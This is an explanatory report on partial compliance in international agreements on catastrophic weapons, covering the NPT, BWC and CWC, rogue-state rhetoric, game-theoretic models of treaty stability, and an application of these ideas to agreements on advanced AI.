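# Rogue states and partial compliance in agreements on catastrophic technologies

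## What partial compliance means and why it matters for catastrophic technologies

Governments have long tried to keep certain weapons out of the world by agreeing not to build them. The widest such agreements now in force are the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Researchers have proposed similar agreements for advanced AI. None of the three treaties has ever bound every state. Some governments never join, some join and cheat, and some leave. Partial compliance means that some states keep the rules and others do not. The term also covers a single state that keeps only some of the rules.

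For many problems, partial compliance still brings most of the benefit. If nine of ten equally polluting countries halve their smoke, the air improves nine tenths as much as it would if all ten did. With weapons that can kill on a very large scale, a single remaining programme can still cause a catastrophe that reaches the countries that complied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each programme working on a dangerous pathogen has a 1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic accident. Ten independent programmes have a combined chance of about 9.6 per cent. If nine shut down, the chance falls to 1 per cent. That reduction is well worth having, but the nine can lower the chance further only by changing what the tenth does.

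The economist Scott Barrett stresses in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. Barrett had fisheries and the ozone layer in mind. Most of his reasoning also applies to weapons, though weapons are much easier to hide than a fishing fleet.

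### What the three weapons treaties require

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it goes into bombs. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but its 35-state board can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or resort to military action. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which compares security agreements to inform AI governance. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never acknowledged its own.

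The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It has 193 members, but Egypt and North Korea never signed it, and Israel signed without ratifying. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out routine inspections. Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also request a "challenge inspection", which can start at 12 hours' notice and which the suspected state has no right to refuse.

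The BWC bans biological weapons in similar terms and has nearly as many members, though Israel is also outside this treaty. It has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily, meet at review conferences and settle suspicions by consulting each other. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under this arrangement until defectors exposed it.

### Holdouts, covert violators and withdrawing states

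A state defects when it pursues the technology that an agreement restricts. It may be a holdout that never joins the agreement, a covert violator that joins but secretly breaks the rules, or a withdrawing state that joins and then leaves, lawfully or not.

India is a clear example of a nuclear holdout. It refused to join the NPT from the start, so its first nuclear test, in 1974, did not violate the treaty. Iran was a covert violator. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, while it was a member of the NPT, it funded a secret programme called the Amad Plan. An exiled opposition group exposed the work in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations. North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, is the standard example of a withdrawing state. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests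 at risk.

The distinction between holdouts, covert violators and withdrawing states matters because other states have different ways to influence each. Inspectors have rights on a member's territory that they lack on a holdout's. A covert violator can lose the benefits of membership, while a withdrawing state has usually decided that it can do without them. A state can also stay outside an agreement without doing what the agreement prohibits. Cuba stayed out of the NPT until 2002 and never built a bomb. A state outside an agreement may be free-riding, which means enjoying the safety of others' restraint without restraining itself, or it may just dislike the treaty.

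### The label "rogue state"

American politicians have called some of these countries "rogue states". In the 1970s the words "rogue", "pariah" and "outlaw" mostly described governments that brutalised their own people, such as Pol Pot's in Cambodia and Idi Amin's in Uganda, according to Homolar's history of the term, *Rebels without a conscience* (2011). Some political scientists of the time instead used "pariah" for Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, which were all seeking nuclear weapons. Saunders notes in *Setting Boundaries* (2006) that all but South Africa were American allies with hostile neighbours.

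Terrorism came into the definition in the 1980s. In 1985 President Reagan denounced a "confederation of terrorist states" made up of Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. Iraq was not on the list; the United States was then backing it in its war against Iran. In *Rogue States*, Frakes traces how crises with Libya, Panama and finally Iraq led officials to treat terrorism, regional aggression and weapons of mass destruction as a single threat. Homolar considers Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94 the decisive episodes. Homolar's press counts fit the North Korean crisis better than the invasion. The term "rogue state" appeared in two American newspaper articles in 1992, the year after the Gulf War, in 12 in 1993, and in 129 in 1996.

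By then the idea of rogue states was US policy. In *Confronting Backlash States* (1994), President Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, called for a strategy to contain and eventually transform such regimes, and named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. In June 2000 the administration switched to the term "states of concern". Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the concern was over terrorism, missiles and "their desire to disrupt the international system", according to the Acronym Institute's record of her remarks. The next administration went back to "rogue" almost at once, and in 2002 President George W. Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil".

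Scholars object to the term "rogue state" on several grounds. O'Sullivan's *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric* (2000) said that nobody had ever set objective criteria for it and called it "a pejorative designation, not an analytical one". The term implied that the countries were beyond rehabilitation, which left room only for punishment, and it pushed Washington towards one policy for very different states. Litwak's *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* found it politically selective. Pakistan is the obvious omission, since it built nuclear weapons and had ties to many of the states on the list. European allies rejected the category altogether. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) argued that the doctrine, which called for forces able to fight two Gulf-sized wars at once, gave the American military a rationale for its budgets after the Soviet threat had gone. Homolar largely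 agrees, and adds that officials based their policy towards rogue states on deterrence even though they described those states as impossible to deter.

The conduct behind the "rogue state" label can be real even if the label is flawed. Saunders quotes Litwak's concession that, except in Cuba's case, the label had its roots in "tangible external behavior of concern", and Homolar allows that the threat may be quite real. O'Sullivan proposed classifying behaviour instead of regimes. This report's terms follow that advice, so "covert violator" describes a state by something it has done and can stop doing.

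### When powerful states break or leave agreements

The same terms apply to the states that enforce agreements. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, arguing that it was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles. According to IAEA reports recounted by Wasil and colleagues, Iran was still complying at first. It cut back its compliance as American sanctions tightened. A single state can also comply with only part of an agreement. Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, but promised to respect the treaty's limits on warheads, which the inspections had helped verify.

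The five recognised nuclear powers also face a long-standing complaint that they have not disarmed. In *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, Pretorius and Sauer argue that the treaty has still not delivered disarmament after 50 years, and they consider withdrawal as a way to force progress. A state that left for that reason would not be seeking a bomb.

Both kinds of grievance came up at the NPT's review conference in New York in spring 2026. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on a sentence permanently ruling out an Iranian bomb (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

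### The basic games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, two states each choose whether to build a weapon or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in three games. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
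| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It builds, the other holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back, the other builds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A state's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other state does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither state gains by switching alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, building is the best response whatever the other state does (4 beats 3 if the other holds back, and 2 beats 1 if it builds). Both states therefore build and get 2, though both would get 3 if they held back. In the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each state wants to hold back if the other will. Holding back together and building together are both equilibria, and fear can lead states to build, which is worse for both. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50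 per cent likely to do the same. In chicken, mutual building is the worst result for both, so each state does best to build if the other holds back and to hold back if the other builds. Each therefore has a reason to commit to building first, so that the other holds back.

Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where even a state that feels completely safe gains by building the technology.

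Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other builds, then builds every year after that. Compared with holding back, cheating gains a state 1 in the first year and loses it 1 in every later year. Cheating brings no net gain if the state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the victim takes three years to notice, that threshold rises from 50 to about 79 per cent. This reasoning fails if the finished weapon leaves the victim unable to respond.

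It also depends on a credible threat, one that the state making it would still want to carry out after the other side cheated. Building for ever after also hurts the punisher, which gets 2 a year instead of 3. Once someone has cheated, both sides would do better to forgive and start again, and a state considering cheating can foresee that. Barrett shows that when three or more states can renegotiate in this way, a self-enforcing treaty with full cooperation may be impossible. Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases need severe penalties, which are hard to make credible.

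### Joining an agreement and keeping it

Enforcing participation means making states want to join a treaty and stay in it, while enforcing compliance means making members obey it. Barrett argues that a state only has to comply with a treaty it belongs to, so strict rules achieve little if members can leave without consequence.

Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter states from staying out gets compliance "free-of-charge", because the worst a member can credibly do is behave as if it had never joined. If the treaty can deter that, it can also deter smaller breaches, which need smaller and more credible penalties. The argument works for conduct that everyone can see. But a covert violator of the NPT can pursue a bomb while collecting the benefits of membership until someone catches it, so weapons treaties have to secure compliance separately, through inspection.

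States keep most of the treaties they sign, but this is weaker evidence that treaties restrain them than it seems. Governments may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, or write rules too weak to be worth breaking. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases we observe are not typical of all the cases that matter. Full membership can mislead in the same way. Barrett notes that every state may join a treaty precisely because it requires too little. The BWC may be an example, since it has many members and no inspectors.

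Governments trying to hold an agreement together must first judge why a given state would defect and how much damage it could do. They then decide which states must join, on what terms, and how much inspection is needed to deter secret cheating. Trade restrictions can persuade states outside the agreement to join, economic dependence can discourage weapons programmes, and export controls can withhold the materials a defector needs. If a state has a programme anyway, the others must choose between bargaining and force. All of these measures require the enforcing states to stay united. Governments would face the same decisions in an agreement on advanced AI.

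## Working out why a state would defect and how much damage it could do

A government that misjudges why another state wants a forbidden weapon will probably choose the wrong remedy. A promise of military protection may persuade a frightened state to stop, but it does nothing to dissuade a leader who wants a test explosion to win back public support. Sanctions may deter a government that is weighing the risks and benefits of breaking a rule, but they achieve little against one that broke it because it lacked the money or staff to comply.

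### Why states seek forbidden weapons

Sagan argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that domestic politics and prestige can matter as much as security in a state's decision to build nuclear weapons. Most American policymakers and scholars had long thought that states build them simply because they face a military threat they cannot meet any other way.

According to the security explanation, states build nuclear weapons in response to other states' weapons. The Soviet Union built a bomb because the United States had one, China because it feared American attack, India because of China, and Pakistan because of India. A state with a nuclear ally it trusts can go without its own bomb.

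India fits this account less well than it appears to. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. Sagan argues that if fear of China had driven the Indian programme, India would have rushed to build its own bomb or looked hard for a nuclear protector. It did neither, and it first tested a bomb ten years after China did. In the meantime the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for a bomb, his successor halted the preparations, and after the successor's death the scientists resumed their lobbying. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test in 1974, she consulted only a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister heard about ten days before the explosion, and nobody asked the armed forces how the weapon would affect their war plans. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the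 month after the test. Sagan admits that this evidence is circumstantial, since Gandhi never explained her decision.

France is Sagan's main example of a state that built the bomb for prestige. West Germany, Italy, Norway and several other European countries faced at least as great a Soviet threat and had as much reason to doubt American protection, yet none of them built a bomb. De Gaulle spoke of the bomb mainly as a condition of French independence and rank. Concern for prestige can also lead a state to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil when it became independent in 1991, and it had given them all up by 1996. Western money and the threat of economic penalties mattered a great deal, but Sagan argues that the NPT also helped, because keeping the weapons would have put Ukraine in the company of North Korea and Iraq, whereas France had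 joined the great powers when it built its bomb.

In this history, profit mostly motivated suppliers. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had bought from companies in the United States and West Germany, among others. Profit is likely to matter more with AI, because the restricted product is itself worth a great deal of money to the companies that make it.

A policy that weakens one of these motives can strengthen another. To reassure allies who might otherwise build their own bombs, the United States has kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. Sagan points out that this policy also signals to ambitious states that great powers make nuclear threats.

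Sagan accepts that security explains the largest number of cases. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* (Farago 2025) goes further and argues that security worries also shape domestic politics and norms. No explanation is reliable enough to settle a new case by itself. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested the causes that statistical studies had proposed and found that few explained the pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it.

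### Whether states break rules by accident or on purpose

All these motives are reasons for a state to break the rules deliberately. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that deliberate violations are unusual. More often, they thought, states fall short because the treaty is ambiguous, the government is unable to do what it promised, or the change takes time. They therefore wanted better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness, with coercion reserved for egregious cases. Political scientists call this view the managerial school.

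Chayes and Chayes conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assumed that states generally tend to comply, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests and officials follow rules by habit.

Several good examples from arms control involve the United States. In the 1970s it put opaque shelters over missile silos despite having promised the Soviet Union not to hide weapons from its satellites. In the 1980s a Pentagon legal unit approved tests of space-based missile defences under secret rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same conduct from Moscow. Incapacity became a worry when the Soviet Union broke up, because its successor states had a duty to destroy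 weapons and many of them might not have had the skill or money to do so.

Chayes and Chayes's hardest case is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union had earlier put radars up to 400 kilometres inside its borders, which was arguably legal, and the United States had let it pass. After years of argument, Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the Krasnoyarsk radar. Chayes and Chayes count this as a success for persuasion, though Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to resolving the dispute.

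Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this is a selection effect, and that compliance looks high because most treaties require little of states. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more in the district that cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra that rehearses less may be playing easier music. A treaty's equivalent of musical difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

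Members are more tempted to break deeper treaties, so these treaties need heavier penalties. In a tariff model by Downs and his co-authors, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent.

The main Cold War agreements on long-range nuclear weapons mostly required little restraint. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The 1991 START treaty required more, cutting accountable warheads by about 40 per cent without any formal penalties. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. *International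 governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) similarly finds no clear case in history in which great powers held back a potent military technology without having a substitute at hand.

The enforcement school, which includes Downs and his co-authors, also has weak examples. Its main case of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Downs and his co-authors cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan had left the treaty before it began building the ship. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, but the US government justified this by a clause allowing extra weight for protection, which is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe. The Japanese and Italian cruisers that were about 20 per cent over their declared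 size are better evidence of cheating.

Later events fit the managerial school's view less well. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes noted that North Korea had accepted inspection under pressure, and that the NPT's holdouts had not openly tested weapons. (India had called its 1974 explosion peaceful.) North Korea has since left the treaty and built a bomb, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998.

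A ban on a decisive weapon would require a great deal of its members, so the high compliance rate of shallow treaties is a poor guide to how well it would hold. The managerial approach is still a sensible way to begin an inquiry. If inspectors ask for an explanation, clarify the rule and offer help, an honest government can correct the violation, and one that keeps breaking the rule can no longer claim that it misunderstood or was unable to comply. This process took years at Krasnoyarsk, which is too long if the defector could finish a weapon in months.

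### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Even without a treaty, a state may hold back because it fears the technology itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Critics of a moratorium say that each state would always do better to race. Roussel and colleagues show that this depends on four variables:

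- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes the leader's victory less sure.

Each state either races or pauses, though "pausing" is slightly misleading because one of the two always develops the technology in the end. A pausing state can still win, but it works slowly and with perfect safety, so there is no risk of catastrophe if it does. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control and both states suffer the catastrophe. That figure is an assumption, loosely based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale.

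The model has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would cost too much to risk |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard will | Pauses if the leader will | Each prefers joint restraint but fears that the other will race, as in the stag hunt |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader can probably win safely, and the laggard can win only by taking risks |
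| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe |

Subversion, where the laggard races while the leader pauses, is the outcome that matters most for partial compliance. In a winner-takes-all contest with a capability gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the model's formulas give the laggard a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause and 38 per cent if only the leader pauses.

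Now suppose both states think that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Pausing is worth 0.12 to the laggard, and racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.21, so the laggard races. The leader expects this. It gets about 0.51 if it pauses anyway and 0.45 if it races too, so it pauses. This lowers the risk of catastrophe for both states from 15 per cent to about 5.7 per cent (15 per cent of 38 per cent), but it also cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent.

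With these settings, Subversion is the outcome when the cost of losing control is between about 1.35 and 3.56. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. If the two states were evenly matched, Subversion would disappear, and any cost between about 1.6 and 8.9 would lead to Trust.

A state that sees its rival racing needs to know which outcome it is in. Reassurance can stop the race in Trust but not in Subversion, where the laggard races even though it expects the leader to pause. The laggard would stop if it feared the technology more or if losing the race were less painful. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the laggard would pause once it rated the harm from losing control above about 2.2, instead of 3.56.

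Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government summits on AI safety. Much of that evidence comes from the United States and Britain. In Subversion, the laggard's own fear decides the outcome, and American polls are weak evidence of that fear.

The model leaves out a good deal, as its creators acknowledge. It includes only two states, but a third could race while they paused, and its creators expect extra competitors to make pausing less attractive. The two states choose only once, so neither can punish the other later or change its mind as the technology gets closer. They know the size of the gap and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one of them wins, although in reality the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own. Each state acts as a single decision-maker, with no elections or rival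 ministries. The model also omits inspections and side payments, and most of the tools for managing a defector depend on one or the other.

### How one state's conduct affects everyone's safety

The damage a defector can do depends on how states' actions combine to produce safety. Suppose ten states agree on a rule and one breaks it. If safety depends on their total effort, as with air pollution, the world still gets nine tenths of the benefit. If it depends on the weakest link, the world may get none. For example, ten countries that store the same lethal virus are only as safe as the least secure laboratory. If safety requires a minimum number of states to comply, the defection removes the benefit only if it takes the total below that minimum, as it would if all ten were needed.

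Political support for an agreement can have a threshold too. A state may give up nuclear weapons only on condition that its neighbours do the same, so one defection can set off others. Kaplow (2014) points out that when such states cannot be sure what the others are doing, they decide based on news about the overall level of compliance. Chayes and Chayes think people exaggerate the danger, since members that gain from their own restraint will keep complying despite a few defectors. But they expect a regime to collapse if enough members defect, or if one major member breaks the rules badly enough. In 1989 Japan had a legal right to opt out of a new ban on the ivory trade. The United States and several European countries pressed it hard to give up that right, because the ban was unlikely to survive if such a large buyer opted out.

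Many weapons programmes fall somewhere between summed effort and weakest link, because each one adds its own risk. Suppose three holdouts each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. With two holdouts it is 33 per cent, with one 18 per cent, and with none zero. Stopping the first programme therefore lowers the risk by 12 percentage points, the second by 15 and the last by 18. The last holdout is worth the most effort, and it may also be the hardest to persuade.

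Counting holdouts can be misleading if their risks differ. One reckless programme with a 3 per cent yearly risk is about as dangerous as three with 1 per cent each. The risks may also be linked. Three programmes that copy the same faulty design may all fail together or not at all. Stopping one or two of them would then reduce the overall risk by less than adding up the separate risks would imply.

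Partial coverage is worth much less when the last holdout is certain to succeed. Suppose that completing a technology is itself the catastrophe, and that three holdouts would complete it in 5, 10 and 15 years. Stopping the two fastest would delay the catastrophe by ten years, while stopping only the slowest would not delay it. The delay has value only if somebody uses it to win over the last holdout or find a defence. If researchers had a 5 per cent chance of finding a defence each year, the delay would raise their chance of finding one in time from 23 per cent to 54 per cent.

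### Telling a frightened state from an ambitious one

A frightened state and an ambitious one may run identical programmes, because a weapon that deters an attack can also support one. Outsiders therefore have to look for other evidence of a state's motive.

Analysts can start with the state's security situation. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, rated each potential builder by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. A weak state with strong enemies and no dependable ally has good reason to be afraid, but that fear may not be what caused the programme. Sagan complains that scholars often begin with a decision to build and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. A useful check is whether equally threatened neighbours also built weapons, a comparison Sagan makes for France.

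A state that mainly wants safety should welcome an ally's protection. After China's nuclear test, Indian officials rejected the idea of a guarantee from any single nuclear power, which could suggest that they wanted a bomb for its own sake. But India had a policy of non-alignment, and its officials doubted that anyone would keep such a promise, so they might have refused even if they mainly wanted safety.

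Leaders' statements are weaker evidence, because leaders have an interest in claiming that they acted for the nation's safety. President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the country had built six bombs because of Soviet expansion and Cuban troops in Angola. The dates fit this account. Yet the government had reportedly planned to reveal the bombs in a crisis, hoping to shock the United States into coming to its aid, which suggests that even a programme that began in fear can become a tool for coercion.

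Outsiders can also look at who takes part in the decision. If generals are planning how to use the weapon, security is probably a serious motive. If only scientists and politicians are involved, as in India in 1974, domestic politics becomes a more likely motive. Secrecy makes this evidence less reliable, since a government hiding a programme will involve few people whatever its motive.

With AI, a defensive project may look aggressive from the outside. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a superintelligence that could disable an enemy's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would see an American project to build one as a threat to their survival, even if Washington had started it only because it feared they would get there first. Some supporters of such a project do not sound defensive, either. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who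 wrote in 2024 that democracies should seek "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman believe that informed states would prefer joint restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If that is right, two governments could each start a project out of fear and mistake the other's for an attempt to gain dominance.

Several weak signs together are better evidence than one. A forecasting model built at PNNL, a US government laboratory, predicted proliferation better when it combined technical and social factors than when it used either alone. Governments can also test a state's motive by offering verified limits on both sides, which should appeal to a frightened state but not to one that wants superiority. However, an ambitious state may accept and then cheat, and a frightened one may refuse because inspections would show its enemies what to bomb. Governments therefore often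 have to bargain before they know which kind of state they are facing.

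## Choosing which states must join and on what terms

Governments drafting an agreement can choose its terms but not its members, because each state decides for itself whether to join. The terms affect which states find joining worthwhile. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a study of pollution treaties, concludes that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing agreement can do little better than no agreement. The same reasoning applies wherever restraint is a burden to the state that practises it but benefits everyone.

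### How large a stable agreement can be

An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works through a simple case in which a state that restrains itself gives up *c* and provides a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. No state restrains itself alone, because *c* is larger than *b*. The members of an agreement, however, decide together. If all *k* members restrain themselves, each gets *kb* − *c*, so they do this only if *kb* is at least *c*.

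Suppose *c* is 5 and *b* is 2, so that *c*/*b* is 2.5. Two members would each give up 5 to gain 4, so they don't act. Three would each give up 5 to gain 6, a net gain of 1.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (neither restrains itself) | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | Yes |

An agreement among three states holds because it needs every member. If one leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves and the leaver loses its gain of 1. An agreement among four fails because, if one leaves, the other three still do better by continuing to restrain themselves. The leaver then gets 6 without restraining itself, instead of the 3 it would get by staying. The three could threaten to stop, but the threat isn't credible because they would be hurting themselves.

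An agreement with three members also passes the external test, since an outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 by joining. An agreement with two members fails it, because a third state could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by joining. The stable agreement has three members whether there are ten states or 190, because the calculation does not depend on the total number of states.

In a world of 150 states, universal restraint would be worth 295 to each state and 44,250 in total. The three-member agreement delivers 885, or 2 per cent of that. If the cost of restraint rises from 5 to 299, even 149 members would get back only 298 each, so the agreement needs all 150 states. All of them join, but each gains just 1, for a total of 150. In this model, large agreements form when the cost of restraint uses up nearly all the benefit, leaving little to gain.

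The gains from a treaty can also be small because states would have acted anyway. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer even if no other country banned them, because a ban was worth so much more than it cost. Similarly, the many NPT members that never wanted a bomb might have gone without one even if there had been no treaty.

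The result also holds when countries can choose how much restraint to exercise. In a model from a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten countries choose how much to cut pollution, and again only three sign an agreement. Their agreement raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

Real agreements often have many more than three members, and *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) surveys several reasons economists have proposed. One is that a state may stay in because it expects others to leave if it does. In the example above, six members could then hold together, because each gets 7, while a state that leaves and expects departures to continue until three members remain would expect only 6. In the version where states choose how much to do, the sizes that hold are 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. This assumes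 that a state that leaves cannot come back. Members can also encourage more states to join by penalizing those that stay out, for example with trade restrictions, or by asking less of everyone who joins.

### Whether joining or obeying is the harder problem

Barrett's 1998 paper also addresses the dispute between the managerial and enforcement schools. It assumes that every member obeys the treaty perfectly, as the managerial school would hope. In the simple case, full cooperation is still possible among at most 1 + *c*/*b* states, the same limit as when members have to deter each other from cheating. Barrett concludes that deterring free-riders is the binding constraint and enforcing compliance is secondary.

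Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation. A state decides whether to join at the start, but it decides whether to comply every day. When a state stays out, the others adjust at once, whereas a cheat benefits from their restraint until they notice. In the example above, a member of the three-state agreement that leaves openly drops from 1 a year to 0. One that cheats in secret gets 4 a year while the other two keep complying, so three undetected years bring it 12, as much as twelve years of honest membership.

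The history of nuclear weapons partly supports Barrett's claim. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) counts only five states outside the NPT, and all but South Sudan are nuclear-armed. But North Korea and Iran both ran programmes while members. The claim fails for biological weapons, because membership of the BWC did not stop the Soviet programme.

Compliance is also a problem in its own right because one state's breach can lead to others. Kaplow found support for this in data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime, whose track record affected how well states later complied.

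Bringing reluctant states into an agreement can worsen compliance, because a state that would otherwise have stayed out may join and cheat in secret. This is still better than leaving it outside if inspections are good enough to detect the cheating.

### Few members with strict terms, or many with loose ones

Economists describe this as a choice between depth and breadth, and environmental treaties show the tension between the two. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, compared a general convention on air pollution in Europe and North America, which had 48 parties, with a protocol under it that required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions and had 22 parties.

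Looser terms can achieve more in total because more states join. Harstad describes a model in which members set their targets by counting all or part of the benefit they bring each other. If they count all of it, three states join and each makes 2 units of effort, for a total of 6. If they count half, five join. Each still makes 2 units, because half the benefit to four partners equals the full benefit to two, so the total rises to 10. If they count a quarter, nine join and the total is 18.

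A loose rule works when safety depends on total effort. It is much less reassuring when safety depends on the weakest link, because it may leave every member with a small stock that could leak.

Strict terms among a few states make sense when those states have nearly all of the dangerous capability. The members can watch each other closely, and the absence of other states matters little until one of them catches up. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has strict terms, banning the weapons outright, but none of its 74 parties at the end of 2025 was nuclear-armed. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against the treaty again in the UN General Assembly in 2025, though the Ban Monitor argues that each new member still adds to the political pressure for disarmament.

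The CWC combines nearly universal membership with demanding inspections, so it seems to avoid the trade-off between the two. Barrett's theory suggests this may be because most governments saw little military value in chemical weapons and so gave up little by joining.

When strict terms cause an agreement to fail, the failure is obvious because the states that matter have not joined. Failure caused by loose terms may go unnoticed, since every state may have joined and complied without having to change its behavior.

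### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds no state until enough states have joined. The clause protects the first states to sign from restraining themselves alone, and in principle it can also remove the incentive to free-ride. In the earlier example with costs of 5 and benefits of 2, suppose there are ten states and the clause requires all ten to join. Each state gets 15 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so it joins.

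But the other nine states may not stick to the clause. If one state refuses to join, the nine can drop the requirement, go ahead without it and get 13 each. The state that refused then gets 18 instead of the 15 it would have had as a member. A state that foresees this will refuse. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help states coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

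The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, is still not in force after thirty years because states have stuck to a demanding clause. As UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains, the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified it, including only 35 of the 44. The missing nine are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran.

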